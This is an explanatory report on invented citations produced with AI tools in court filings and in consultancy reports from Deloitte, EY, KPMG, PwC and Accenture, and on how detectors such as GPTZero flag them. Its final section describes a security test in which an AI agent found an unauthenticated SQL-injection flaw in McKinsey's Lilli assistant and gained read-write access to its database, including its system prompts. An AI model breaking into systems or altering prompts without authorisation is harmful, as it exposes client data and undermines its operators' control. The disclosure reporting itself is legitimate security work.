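Wilner wrote that he had nearly put the false material in a judicial order. If a judge does so, later researchers may find an invented case in a genuine opinion. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how legal databases represent such cases.

Copeland could not tell whether one of the tools had returned false results or he had made errors when copying out his research. The case is therefore weak evidence against CoCounsel or Westlaw, but stronger evidence that access controls have limits. Keech and Vahedy had no access to CoCounsel at their firm and swore that they had not used AI. The firm's block on AI tools worked, but it had no effect on text from outside the firm.

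A firm is safer if it checks every citation in the final document, whoever supplied it. A rule that lawyers must tell colleagues when they have used AI would have helped here, but it relies on disclosure by the same person who skipped the check, and Copeland already knew the State Bar of California's guidance on AI.

Boies Schiller, the firm that caught Sullivan & Cromwell's errors, had missed similar ones a few months earlier in 2026. A lawyer at a small firm, Just Food Law, used generative AI on a filing in a proposed class action against Amazon, and co-counsel at Boies Schiller failed to catch the invented content. Both firms' lawyers apologised to the court, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026). Opposing counsel have a stronger reason to look for mistakes than co-counsel, who have reasons to trust each other.

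Courts disagree about how to treat a lawyer who receives a finished brief. The Wyoming judge fined the local counsel in the Morgan & Morgan case. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over AI-generated citations, but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two of them. The judge spared the local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility for it, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. This leniency is humane, but it weakens local counsel's incentive to insist on receiving a draft in time to read it.

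### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the best-known public list of such cases. According to the software vendor Vaquill AI, the list had 2,184 entries on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States.

The list grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and Charlotin had listed 1,352 by late April 2026. It gained nearly three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and has gained about five a day since.

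*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's list, includes decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not normally enough, although Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. Most entries involve fabricated citations, but other invented arguments also count. The list does not cover all false citations or all uses of AI in court.

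The total does not show how often lawyers who use AI file false citations. Calculating that rate would require the number of AI-assisted filings, which nobody knows, and an estimate of how many errors go unnoticed. Five new entries a day could mean that lawyers are becoming more careful but using AI much more, or that judges have stopped writing about every instance. The entries also do not distinguish a firm's own assistant from a public chatbot unless the court identified the tool.

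eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth, on the ground that it should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. The argument is not conclusive. Opponents and judges now look for invented citations in new filings, but few people have a reason to recheck briefs from closed cases.

The inclusion rule also leaves out errors that firms resolve without a ruling. Wilner's order in *Lacey* plainly qualifies, but the Prince Global motion would qualify only if Judge Glenn had discussed its AI errors in a decision, however many the firm itself admitted. Reports and memos that go only to a client are also missing, because no judge reads them unless the client sues.

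## Deloitte: false references in reports bought by governments

In 2025, outside readers found invented sources in two reports that governments had bought from Deloitte, the largest of the Big Four accounting and consulting firms. Consultants' reports, unlike court filings, have no opponent who gains by finding their mistakes. Deloitte Australia had reviewed a system of automated welfare penalties, and Deloitte Canada had drawn up a province's health workforce plan. Official letters show that staff prepared the references in the Australian report with ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house assistant. Deloitte has not named the tool used in the Canadian case.

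### The welfare review and its invented sources

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the Targeted Compliance Framework. Under the framework, software suspends or cuts welfare payments when recipients do not meet their obligations. Deloitte had to compare the software's code with the law and policy behind it. Its 237-page final report, dated 4 July 2025, described poor documentation, undetected defects and a punitive model that worsened the effects of system errors. The welfare advocacy group ACOSS said in a statement, *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report*, that Deloitte could not give an assurance that the framework operated lawfully.

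Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford with a book he had never heard of. He told the Associated Press that it was either an AI hallucination or "the world's best kept secret" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). On 22 August, the *Australian Financial Review* asked about two books by Crawford, an article by Carolyn Adams and another by Terry Carney. Crawford had confirmed that neither book existed. The Adams article could not be found, and Carney's had a different title.

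Deloitte told the department the same day that the errors were only in the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the newspaper found one in the main text. On page 58, the report summarised *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case on "robodebt", an earlier scheme that automatically raised debts against welfare recipients. It quoted "Justice Davis", at paragraphs 25 and 26, on what a decision-maker must prove. The judge was Jennifer Davies, and she had issued consent orders, which both sides agree on. The orders contain neither the quotation nor paragraphs 25 and 26. The report also gave *Amato* the citation of an unrelated migration case in three places. These details come from emails and a footnote check that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released under freedom of information law.

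The department's staff checked all 141 footnotes in the final report and marked more than 40 entries for review. Many had small faults, such as a missing co-author or an outdated link. Staff could not find about a dozen of the cited works, though some may exist. They also passed the same Carney article twice, even though two Deloitte documents placed it in different journals.

### Which tool produced the errors

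On 2 September Deloitte wrote to the Department of Finance to explain the errors. The department was deciding whether they counted as a "Significant Event" under the government's contract with the firm. In the letter, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released, Deloitte said its staff had used MyAssist and ChatGPT for two tasks just before issuing the report. They had asked the tools to shorten a summary of *Amato*, and to complete and format a source list and draft citations, which staff supplied, according to a style guide.

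MyAssist ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o models in a private cloud that Deloitte managed, so unlike ChatGPT it was an in-house assistant. Deloitte did not say which errors came from MyAssist and which from ChatGPT, so the case is only partial evidence against MyAssist.

Deloitte's explanation fits some of the errors well. The Carney reference had the right author, journal, volume and year, but the wrong title. One of Crawford's supposed books had the same publisher and year as a real book containing a chapter she co-wrote. A model told to complete a partial reference could easily produce either error.

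Other errors are harder to explain if a chatbot only formatted the references. Deloitte's proposed correction for the Adams article was an article on a different subject, from a different journal and year. Two web addresses in the footnotes also ended in fragments such as "dewr.gov.au+2", which look like the source labels in ChatGPT's search answers. If so, someone had probably used a chatbot to find sources as well as to format them.

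Deloitte said the whole team had received training, including on the need to check AI output against source materials. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

### What the revised report disclosed

Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a fuller review, and the firm sent the department a corrected report dated 26 September. The department published it on 3 October, the Friday before a long weekend. In the methodology section, Deloitte now disclosed that it had used a "tool chain", a set of linked programs built around OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The department held the licence and hosted the programs on its own Microsoft cloud account. The stated purpose was to deal with "traceability and documentation gaps" (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*).

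The note was accurate but misleading. The department had approved the tool chain for analysing the software's code, after assessing a proposal from Deloitte. Deloitte had told the Department of Finance that MyAssist and ChatGPT caused the errors, but the note mentioned neither. A reader of the revised report could easily conclude that the invented references came from a system run by the client.

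The department had some responsibility because it hosted the tool chain. It controlled the account, so it could decide what data the tool chain received and could have kept a record of its use. By approving the tool for code analysis, it also accepted some of the risk that the tool was unsuitable. But it had paid for an independent review, and Deloitte's job included checking the tool's output before relying on it.

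The department neither hosted nor approved the tools that Deloitte used on the references. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary, complained in a letter on 8 September that Deloitte had "at no point" told the department that AI had caused the errors. The letter is in a second set of documents from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025).

The department had one chance to catch the invented sources. On 1 July an official sent Deloitte a list of faults in the draft, including broken links in 11 footnotes. The invented books and articles had no links, so checking links could not expose them. A library search would have exposed them, but a client can reasonably expect its consultant to have opened the works it cites.

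### The refund

In the same letter, Rishniw asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11 including sales tax. Her reasons were that the report did not meet professional standards and that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. The Department of Finance later told a Senate hearing that Deloitte had refunded A$97,587, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*. That is about 22 percent of the fee. The US$290,000 in some press reports is roughly the value of the whole contract, not the refund. Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, thought Deloitte should return the entire fee.

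Deloitte was slow to give its client a full account. On 2 September it assured the Department of Finance that the client knew the cause of the errors. HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* reports that Deloitte withdrew that statement after Rishniw's letter. On 14 October the firm's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, sent a formal apology, in which Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion".

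### Whether the findings survive

Deloitte added a note to the revised report saying that the changes "in no way impact or affect the substantive content, findings and recommendations", as quoted by Willison (2025), in *Deloitte to pay money back to Albanese government after using AI*. The department said publicly that the substance of the review stood and the recommendations had not changed. But Rudge told the *Australian Financial Review* that nobody could trust the recommendations, because "the core analysis was done by an AI" and Deloitte had not originally disclosed it. The department had been less confident in private. Rishniw wrote to Deloitte that the errors "risk undermining the substance and credibility of the analysis and recommendations".

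A conclusion that cites a false source can still be sound if other evidence supports it. Readers can test this by setting the reference aside and checking what evidence is left.

Deloitte's findings about the software stand without the false references, such as the book attributed to Crawford, because they rest mainly on the code, the department's own documents and interviews with its staff. According to Austaxpolicy, the Commonwealth Ombudsman had separately found that agencies had unlawfully cancelled payments under the framework. The department also accepted Deloitte's findings, even though they criticised its own system.

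The legal and academic passages are weaker. This table compares the four sources the newspaper first questioned with the corrections Deloitte proposed on 22 August.

| Source in the July report | Pages | Deloitte's proposed correction |
|---|---|---|
| Crawford, a book on welfare and the rule of law | 52, 58, 73, 75, 78, 88 | One chapter that she co-wrote, with no page numbers |
| Crawford, a book on administrative discretion | 53 | A book on executive power that she co-edited |
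| Adams, an article on social security | 12 | Her article on the information commissioner's office, plus an article by two other authors |
| Carney, an article on automated compliance | 26, 27, 35 | The same article under its real title |

The six footnotes to the first Crawford book cited pages ranging from 45 to 125. Deloitte proposed to replace all six citations with the same chapter, so a reader could not tell which part of the chapter supported which claim. For the second book, the department's checker thought Deloitte had meant a third work, Crawford's 2017 book on the constitution.

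Rudge complained that the revised report replaced single invented references with five or more real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had never rested on a particular source. His inference is persuasive for the Adams reference. If the consultants had read a real article and the software had garbled its details, they could have corrected the reference, but they proposed two others instead. The inference is less persuasive for Carney, where the real article is easy to identify.

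Even with the right title, the Carney reference apparently does not support the recommendation Deloitte cited it for on page 35, which was to plan the system's development around modular software. The newspaper pointed out in its query that Carney argues against excessively restrictive conditions on welfare. Deloitte replied that the conflict was "largely academic" and that modular software would allow more individual treatment. That may be true, and modular design is ordinary engineering advice that needs no support from a welfare scholar, but the footnote gave the recommendation academic backing that it apparently did not have.

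Similarly, the principle in the false quotation from *Amato*, that a decision-maker needs evidence of a debt, may well be good law, but Justice Davies did not state it in those orders. An official who repeated the passage in a legal argument would have attributed invented words to a judge.

Rudge goes too far when he rejects all the recommendations, because errors in footnotes that MyAssist or ChatGPT formatted are not evidence that a different tool misread the code. But his concern about the code analysis is reasonable. Deloitte admitted that its review of output from both MyAssist and the tool chain had missed some errors, and it did not say whether any were in the code analysis. An independent programmer could check this by repeating a sample of the analysis by hand, but neither Deloitte nor the department has said that anyone did.

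The main findings about the welfare system therefore probably stand, but Deloitte's "in no way" is too strong. The firm had to rewrite a passage of legal analysis, and at least one recommendation lost the support cited for it. Deloitte had checked the September version's references without AI, but a third version replaced that one on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections", according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page.

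### Newfoundland and Labrador's health workforce plan

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador is short of nurses and doctors. In March 2023 it hired Deloitte to write a Health Human Resources Plan. *Health Human Resources Plan to Improve System Underway as Contract Awarded* (Government of Newfoundland and Labrador, 2023) valued the contract at C$1.1 million. The province eventually paid just under C$1.6 million in eight instalments, according to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025). The province published the 526-page plan in May 2025 to guide about ten years of hiring.

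In November a local news outlet, The Independent, found that the plan cited at least four research papers that did not exist or that it could not trace (*Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*). One was cited for the claim that paying staff to join or stay saves money over time. Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor named as a co-author, said her team had never done such an analysis or had the financial data for it. Another was cited for the claim that local recruitment is usually the most cost-effective strategy. Gail Tomblin Murphy, who was named as an author, said that the paper did not exist and that she had worked with only three of the six other people named.

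A third citation, on stress among respiratory therapists during the pandemic, had a working link to the right journal's website, but the link led to an article on something else. The journal's owner later confirmed that it had never published the cited paper. A check for broken links, like the one the Australian official made, would have missed the error, because finding it required opening the page and comparing the titles.

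Deloitte acknowledged that all four citations were wrong. It told The Independent that AI "was not used to write the report" but was "selectively used to support a small number of research citations" (*Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*). This could mean that staff asked a tool to format references they already had, or that they wrote the claims first and then asked it for supporting papers. MacLeod's account makes the second more likely for the paper on incentives, since her team had no such study for a tool to cite incorrectly.

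Chris Bruce, a resident who complained to the province's accounting regulator, called this a backwards way to do research. He argued that consultants should read the literature before drawing conclusions, and accused Deloitte of trying to sell a particular path. No evidence of such a motive has emerged, but his point about method is sound. The Morgan & Morgan lawyer had likewise asked his firm's tool to add case law to a draft he had already written.

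As in Australia, Deloitte stood by its recommendations. The provincial health department argued in 2026 that the plan's lasting value was its model for forecasting staff numbers, and that the false citations did not affect this model. That is plausible, and the claim about respiratory therapists was uncontroversial. But the argument does not cover the two claims about cost. The cited studies provide no evidence for either claim. Both may be true, but the province could rely on them when deciding how much to spend on bonuses or where to recruit.

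Deloitte did not answer The Independent's questions about a refund, and no refund has become public. The accounting regulator investigated Bruce's complaint but dropped the case in May 2026, after finding that the province's contract was with Deloitte Inc., a consulting company, not Deloitte LLP, the accounting firm it regulates. No accountant under its authority had worked on the plan. Brake (2026), in *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*, points out that the consulting company benefits from a reputation that the regulated firm has earned. The plan used only the name "Deloitte" until its last page.

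### What the two governments changed

The Australian government first checked for errors in Deloitte's other work. The Department of Finance, which had learned of the problem from the press, wrote to every federal agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year to ask about the quality of its work. On 27 October the department asked Deloitte whether other clients had raised similar concerns and how it knew that its other reports were free of such errors. The department also began investigating whether Deloitte had broken the government's code of conduct for suppliers, which could lead to further repayments. The investigation was still open on 3 December 2025, according to an *Australian Financial Review* story reproduced in Media Dragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), and no result appears to be public. The story also says that the partner responsible for the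 report was leaving Deloitte.

HRD reported that Australian officials told the large consultancies they would have to disclose where they had used generative AI on government work, and that some agencies began adding AI transparency clauses to their contracts. In Newfoundland and Labrador, the premier's office had said it was "not prioritizing" a review of AI policy, even after false citations were found in university researchers' earlier report on education. After the Deloitte story, it ordered a review of possible guidelines. Brake reports that the government has since changed its policy on disclosing AI in procurement.

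Internal emails obtained by The Independent show that provincial officials sent Deloitte a draft of the government's press statement and that the firm asked for a small edit. The health department says it consulted Deloitte only to confirm the timeline of the citation review. The health minister rejected the draft and wrote her own statement.

Disclosure rules would have helped the Australian department, which could have asked how Deloitte had checked the references before accepting the report. Breach of a contract clause also gives a client firmer grounds for a refund than breach of the consultant's internal policy. But disclosure rules have the weakness already seen in *Lacey*, and Deloitte's staff had ignored their own firm's version of the rule. Disclosure also doesn't identify false references. To find them, a government could require the consultant to supply a copy of every source it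 cites, with the supporting passage marked, and then check a sample itself before paying the final instalment. Neither government appears to have adopted such a requirement.

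## EY, KPMG, PwC and Accenture: false sources in published research

Between May and November 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and bad citations, challenged publications linked to four more large consultancies over false or garbled sources. Governments had paid for Deloitte's reports, but the EY, KPMG and PwC publications were free studies meant to attract clients, known in the trade as "thought leadership". No firm has named an AI tool, and nothing public shows that an in-house assistant wrote any of the publications.

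| Publication | Citations GPTZero faulted | What happened to the text |
|---|---|---|
| EY Canada, on fraud in loyalty schemes | 16 of 27 | EY withdrew it |
| KPMG International, on agentic AI | All but 5 of 45 | KPMG took it off websites while it investigated |
| PwC Middle East, four reports | 4 under a strict definition, and many more as unsupported | PwC said it was updating some citations |
| Accenture and IE University, on agriculture | 15 of 89 | Accenture said it would correct and republish it |
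| Accenture researchers, two papers | 7 of 102 and 9 of 54 | No response reported |

### How GPTZero decides that a citation is false

GPTZero's software collects consulting reports from the web and runs their references through a tool called Hallucination Check. The tool searches the open web and academic databases for each cited work, as Fortune (2026) described, and an employee then reviews the results. This can produce strong evidence. If a journal volume does not contain the cited article and the named authors never wrote it, the citation is false, whether a person or an AI produced it. Anyone with a library login can repeat the check.

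The check by hand is essential because the tool alone is less reliable. GPTZero told Fortune that the tool was more than 99 percent accurate. In *Chasing the Hallucinations*, its series that covers EY, KPMG and PwC, the company says more narrowly that the tool catches 99 of 100 flawed citations but raises more false alarms because it flags any citation it cannot verify online. If a report had 100 references, 10 of them false, and the tool wrongly flagged one in ten of the sound ones, it would flag about 19 references, nearly half of them sound.

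GPTZero also defines "hallucinated" broadly. A citation can count as hallucinated even if its source exists, for example because it merges two real works, paraphrases a title or alters the list of authors.

A score for AI-written text is much weaker evidence. It estimates from the wording whether a machine wrote a passage, not whether the passage is true, and Fortune notes that critics have often faulted such detectors for false positives. GPTZero put the chance that one PwC report was entirely AI-generated at 84 percent, then at 100 percent once it left out the references and other end matter, though no detector can be that certain. Text with false citations can also score low. GPTZero had found this in academic papers, where many authors apparently used AI mainly for their references.

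The company has a commercial interest in alarming results. It promoted its EY findings with a press release whose subject line gave the text score, "72% AI-generated", according to Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations*. Its investigations end by inviting readers to try the tool. The company chooses which reports to write about, so these cases cannot show how common the problem is. Findings checked by the *Financial Times* or confirmed by the organisations named in a report deserve more trust.

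### EY: broken links and a borrowed invention

In late 2025, EY Canada published *Points of Attack*, a 44-page study of cyber fraud in customer loyalty schemes, under the names of two partners and a senior manager. The firm's consultants used the study to promote cybersecurity services, *International Accounting Bulletin* reported, citing the *Financial Times*.

The 16 bad sources GPTZero counted were fabricated, misattributed or linked to broken pages, according to Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'*. GPTZero printed eight examples, and the only reason it gave for flagging four of them was that the address led to an error page. It conceded that one of those four articles might have existed and been removed. Websites often move or delete pages, and GPTZero's own definition of a hallucinated citation excludes dead links. An archive of old web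 pages would often show whether a missing article had existed.

A much stronger example is EY's citation of a McKinsey "Loyalty Economics Report (2022)". GPTZero could find no trace of it except in the source list of a post on Financial IT, a small British trade site, published six months before EY's study. The post said that more than $200 billion in loyalty points sit idle each year, and EY used nearly the same words. Retrieval does not protect an AI tool against bad sources. If EY's staff used AI here, the tool may not have invented the reference but found the post and copied one that was already false, as a hurried person could also have done.

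The report also contradicted itself, which a careful editor could have caught without looking anything up. The executive summary valued all the world's loyalty points at $200 billion and said that 30 to 50 percent go unused, but page 10 gave $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone. If at most half of all points are unused, the total would have to be at least $400 billion.

EY removed the study and said it was reviewing how the study came to be published. The firm told the *Financial Times* that the study was not connected to any client work. The withdrawal supports GPTZero's general finding but does not confirm each of the 16 faults.

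### KPMG: real organisations and false claims about them

KPMG International's *Total Experience* (October 2025) presented the firm's annual study of customer experience and the use of agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. All 45 of its citations were in short case studies of organisations around the world.

The *Financial Times* verified the errors and asked the organisations concerned about some of the claims. Swissinfo carries the full article as *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*. KPMG had written that the Swiss bank UBS used AI agents in investment advice, risk management and compliance monitoring. UBS called this "factually incorrect" and said it would ask KPMG to remove it. Swiss Federal Railways said a claim about its travel-planning agents was "not accurate", and Transport for London called one about managing congestion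 "misleading". KPMG also wrote that NHS Greater Manchester used agents to triage patients and predict readmissions. The health service said this "doesn't really align" with the apparent source, a press release about a tool for lung cancer. These replies are the best evidence in any of the four cases, because the organisations know what systems they run.

The UBS citation was one of the five that GPTZero accepted as real. The magazine article exists under the title KPMG gave, but according to GPTZero it does not describe AI agents. GPTZero graded 33 of the citations twice, once for whether the source existed as cited and once for whether it supported the text. The table combines the two sets of grades.

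| GPTZero's verdict on the citation | Source supports the text | Supports it in part | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucinated | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Only one of the five real citations fully supported its claim, while six of the 16 "hallucinated" ones led to a source that did. The numbers are small and the grading was uneven. For example, GPTZero marked one source as giving no support because the footnote seemed to be two paragraphs too late, which is a layout error. Even so, a program that checked only whether sources exist would have approved the UBS claim and rejected several statements whose only fault was a garbled reference.

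GPTZero suspects that someone asked an AI research tool for examples of agentic AI in each country, and that the tool misrepresented ordinary sources to provide them. That would explain why KPMG claimed that a Japanese railway uses AI agents and cited a 2019 press release from the railway that does not mention AI. It would also resemble the Wyoming case, in which a lawyer asked for authorities as if they existed. But this remains a guess, because KPMG has not described how its staff wrote the report.

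One of GPTZero's suspicions looks weak. KPMG wrote that 55 percent of chief executives rank AI "as their top investment priority", but in another publication that month it wrote that 71 percent call it "a top investment priority". GPTZero allowed that there might be an innocent explanation, and the obvious one is that fewer people will rank something first than will count it among their top priorities.

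KPMG said it expected staff to follow its guidelines on AI, which require people to validate content and verify sources.

### PwC: sources that do not support the text

In July 2026 GPTZero published its findings on four PwC Middle East reports from 2024 to 2026, and the *Financial Times* verified errors in them. The reports covered public services, electric and autonomous vehicles, the security of vehicle charging, and agentic AI. Only four citations across the reports met GPTZero's strict definition of a hallucination. The clearest cited an article on electric vehicles and air quality in Riyadh. *International Accounting Bulletin* reports that researchers found no record of the article in the cited journal or under the supposed authors' names.

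Most of the other faults were citations that did not support the claims attached to them. PwC wrote that China had 13 million public charging points, but according to GPTZero, the figure in the International Energy Agency report it cited is 3.58 million. PwC also cited a page on packaging laws for a statement about batteries.

GPTZero's most striking accusation concerns "Citizen Pulse", a system for analysing public feedback that PwC promoted in its report *Transforming Governance*. PwC wrote that Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia were using it, but the sources were mostly the home pages of government portals, and none mentioned the product. GPTZero concluded that PwC appeared to have hallucinated the product and its customers, which goes further than the evidence. It is safer to call the claims unsupported. PwC Australia seems to have run surveys under the same name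 between 2018 and 2023, and GPTZero accepts that some of the claims might hold if the name covered ordinary surveys. No denial from the four governments has emerged, whereas UBS and the others did contradict KPMG.

One clue to which tool was used is the tag "utm_source=chatgpt.com" in a web address in the charging report. *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) lists the tag among the signs of AI use. The tag suggests that somebody copied the link from ChatGPT rather than from ChatPwC, the firm's own assistant, but it does not show who wrote the surrounding text.

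PwC Middle East said it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations" and that it had quality controls for research. It did not explain how the errors got in, according to eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports* (2026). Updating the citations may not be enough, because PwC has to change any claim that no source supports.

### Accenture: whether people or AI made the errors

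GPTZero faulted 31 citations in three Accenture papers, but the firm's reported response concerns only one, a 2025 policy paper on agriculture by its African arm and IE University in Spain. Accenture told the *Financial Times* that its review had found "human error" and "no evidence" of AI hallucinations, according to Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026). Despite the headline, Tech Times UK warns against treating the 31 as invented studies, because GPTZero's count includes real publications with a wrong title, date or author.

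Accenture's denial deserves some weight, because the firm could question its staff and read their drafts, which outsiders could not. About one citation in six in the agriculture paper was faulty, a far smaller share than in EY's study, and people garbled references long before AI. Toby Murray, who helps to select papers for a computer security conference, complained in May 2026 that reviewers were flagging small errors as possible hallucinations, although tools such as Google Scholar also make them.

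Human error also explains some of the faults well. The paper credited AI with detecting a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador with 99.1 percent accuracy, but GPTZero said the cited study was about Africa. A tired author could easily make that mistake. Human error is a less plausible explanation for sources or events that never existed. The *Financial Times* also reported case studies that apparently did not exist, according to Sina's *埃森哲被指发布充斥AI幻觉论文，曾裁员不会用AI员工* (2026). Accenture declined to say how it had ruled out AI. GPTZero acknowledges that its detection tools cannot definitively prove that a language model was involved.

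Accenture has promised to correct the agriculture paper, so the paper almost certainly contains errors, but their cause has not been established. IE University said its authors were reviewing the sources and data and would correct any errors they confirmed.

Accenture employees posted the other two papers, *ContextEcho* and *Authenticity Debt*, on a public server in 2026 under the company's name. GPTZero accepts that they were not official Accenture publications. They are poor evidence about the firm's editorial review, which may never have covered them, and the "human error" finding can't be assumed to apply to them.

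### What the errors reveal about review

There is evidence of poor review whether or not AI wrote the texts. Two EY partners put their names to a study that contradicted itself about its headline figure. KPMG practices in several countries issued versions of the same report, generally identical except for the foreword and contact details, and each new version was a chance to check the text. The Belgian or Swiss office may well have assumed that the international office had already checked it, much as the second and third signers did in Wyoming.

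KPMG and PwC both pointed to rules that already required checking. Neither has said whether a reviewer skipped the check or did it badly. The checks were simple. Someone at EY could have opened the links, and someone at KPMG could have asked UBS whether the description was right, as a journalist later did. Some firms are also looking to software. *Detecting AI Mistakes Before They Reach the Client*, by Rossignol and Luo, describes a McKinsey project to combine human review with automatic detection.

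These failures do not prove that the same firms' paid work is as bad. Consultancies produce many marketing studies, no paying client checks them, and partners probably read them less closely than reports that earn a fee. But the Deloitte reports, which were written for paying clients, also contained invented sources.

### How false figures spread

A consultancy's name makes a weak figure look reliable. The earliest known source for the figure of $200 billion in idle points is a little-known trade site, which attributed it to an invented McKinsey report. Once EY had repeated the figure, readers could cite EY without learning that the McKinsey report did not exist. GPTZero found that an article in *The Canberra Times*, which more than 60 Australian newspapers carried, had referred to the EY study, but GPTZero did not say which of the study's claims the article used. Trade publications and a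 large Czech newspaper covered KPMG's report.

Chatbots that search the web can pass on such claims too. GPTZero asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity how long it takes on average to detect loyalty fraud, and all three drew on EY's study. It got similar results with the KPMG and PwC reports. GPTZero selected these examples, and there may be few other sources on such a narrow question, so the results do not show how often this happens. An in-house assistant that searches the web could likewise put EY's figure into a client's report with a correct citation to EY, and a checker would pass it unless they followed up EY's own sources.

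Press coverage of the errors introduced new ones. Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations* (2026) gave the value of the unused points as $200 million instead of $200 billion. Information Age reported that more than 70 percent of EY's citations were AI-generated and either made up or wrong, but the actual count was 16 of 27, or 59 percent. It had probably confused the citation count with the 72 percent text score.

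Withdrawing a report does not correct the articles that have already used it. It also makes them harder to check, because readers who follow a link to EY's study now find a missing page and cannot easily tell whether the study was withdrawn or never existed. A notice at the old address listing the false claims would be more useful.

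## McKinsey: the security flaw in the assistant Lilli

On 28 February 2026 CodeWall, a one-man security company, used an AI agent to break into the database behind Lilli, McKinsey's in-house assistant. Unlike the earlier cases, which concerned what the tools wrote, this failure concerned the data the assistant stored. McKinsey has confirmed the flaw and says it fixed it within hours. The two companies give very different impressions of how serious it was, mainly because CodeWall describes the data an intruder could have reached, while McKinsey describes the data it found had been read.

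### What Lilli does and what it stores

According to McKinsey's *Building Lilli at the speed of change*, a small team made a proof of concept for Lilli in one week in March 2023, and the first full version took about five weeks. The firm tested it with 200 staff, began a wider release in July and had opened it to all staff by October. Lilli runs on a large model hosted by an outside cloud provider, along with five smaller models that McKinsey trained to interpret questions and improve the relevance of answers.

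Lilli answers questions by retrieving passages from McKinsey's knowledge base, and it cites the documents it used. In early 2025 Jacky Wright, then McKinsey's technology chief, told the technology news site The Stack that Lilli also ranks and filters the passages before it writes an answer.

*McKinsey leans on AI to make PowerPoints faster, draft proposals* (El Chmouri, 2025) reported that more than 75 percent of staff used Lilli every month. They could also use ChatGPT, but Lilli was the only tool they could give confidential client data. The rule sensibly keeps client information out of public chatbots, but it also puts the whole firm's most sensitive material in one system.

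### From the test to McKinsey's statement

CodeWall sells security tests that AI agents carry out. Its founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that he had asked a model to suggest high-profile organisations with published rules for outside security researchers, and that it had picked McKinsey.

Lilli had more than 200 interfaces through which other software could send it requests, and 22 of them required no login. The agent found that one of these 22 allowed SQL injection, a type of flaw known since the 1990s, in which a database treats part of a request as a command. Within two hours, the agent could read and change the entire live database, according to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*.

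CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March. On 2 March McKinsey's head of information security replied, and the firm closed the open interfaces, blocked public access to their documentation and took a development environment offline. CodeWall published its account on 9 March. On 11 March McKinsey (2026) said in a statement that its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that "client data or client confidential information were accessed" by the researcher or any other unauthorised party.

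It is unclear whether CodeWall had permission. Price argues that McKinsey's disclosure policy amounted to explicit authorisation. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026), the security analyst Edward Kiledjian replies that such a policy is not blanket permission to explore a live database, and that nobody has confirmed it covered Lilli. Digital Health Insights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey’s AI platform in two hours* (2026) treats the test as part of McKinsey's programme for ethical hackers. It says the programme covers "designated" systems but does not show that Lilli was one of them.

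McKinsey does not seem to have objected much at the time. According to Price, McKinsey's security team proofread and amended CodeWall's post and agreed on the publication date. If so, McKinsey had a chance to dispute the figures before publication, which is a modest reason to believe them. It has not publicly confirmed any of them.

### What each side's claim covers

Kiledjian distinguishes three things that CodeWall's post conflates: the data an intruder could have reached, the data the agent read, and the data it took. CodeWall's figures mostly describe the data an intruder could have reached. McKinsey's statement addresses only whether client information was read.

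| CodeWall's figure | Names or contents | Whether McKinsey's statement covers it |
|---|---|---|
| 46.5 million chat messages | Contents, in unencrypted text | Only where they hold client information |
| 728,000 files | Apparently names and download links | Only where they hold client information |
| 57,000 user accounts | Account records | No |
| 95 sets of system prompts and model settings | Contents, and CodeWall says the agent could have changed the prompts | No |
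| 3.68 million passages from the knowledge base | Contents, with storage locations | Only where they hold client information |

The total of 46.5 million chat messages is plausible. McKinsey has reported more than 500,000 prompts a month, which over the 32 months from July 2023 would make about 16 million prompts, or 32 million messages if each received one reply. Use was still growing when McKinsey gave that figure, so the true total could be higher. The 57,000 accounts exceed McKinsey's staff of about 40,000, and probably include accounts of people who have left.

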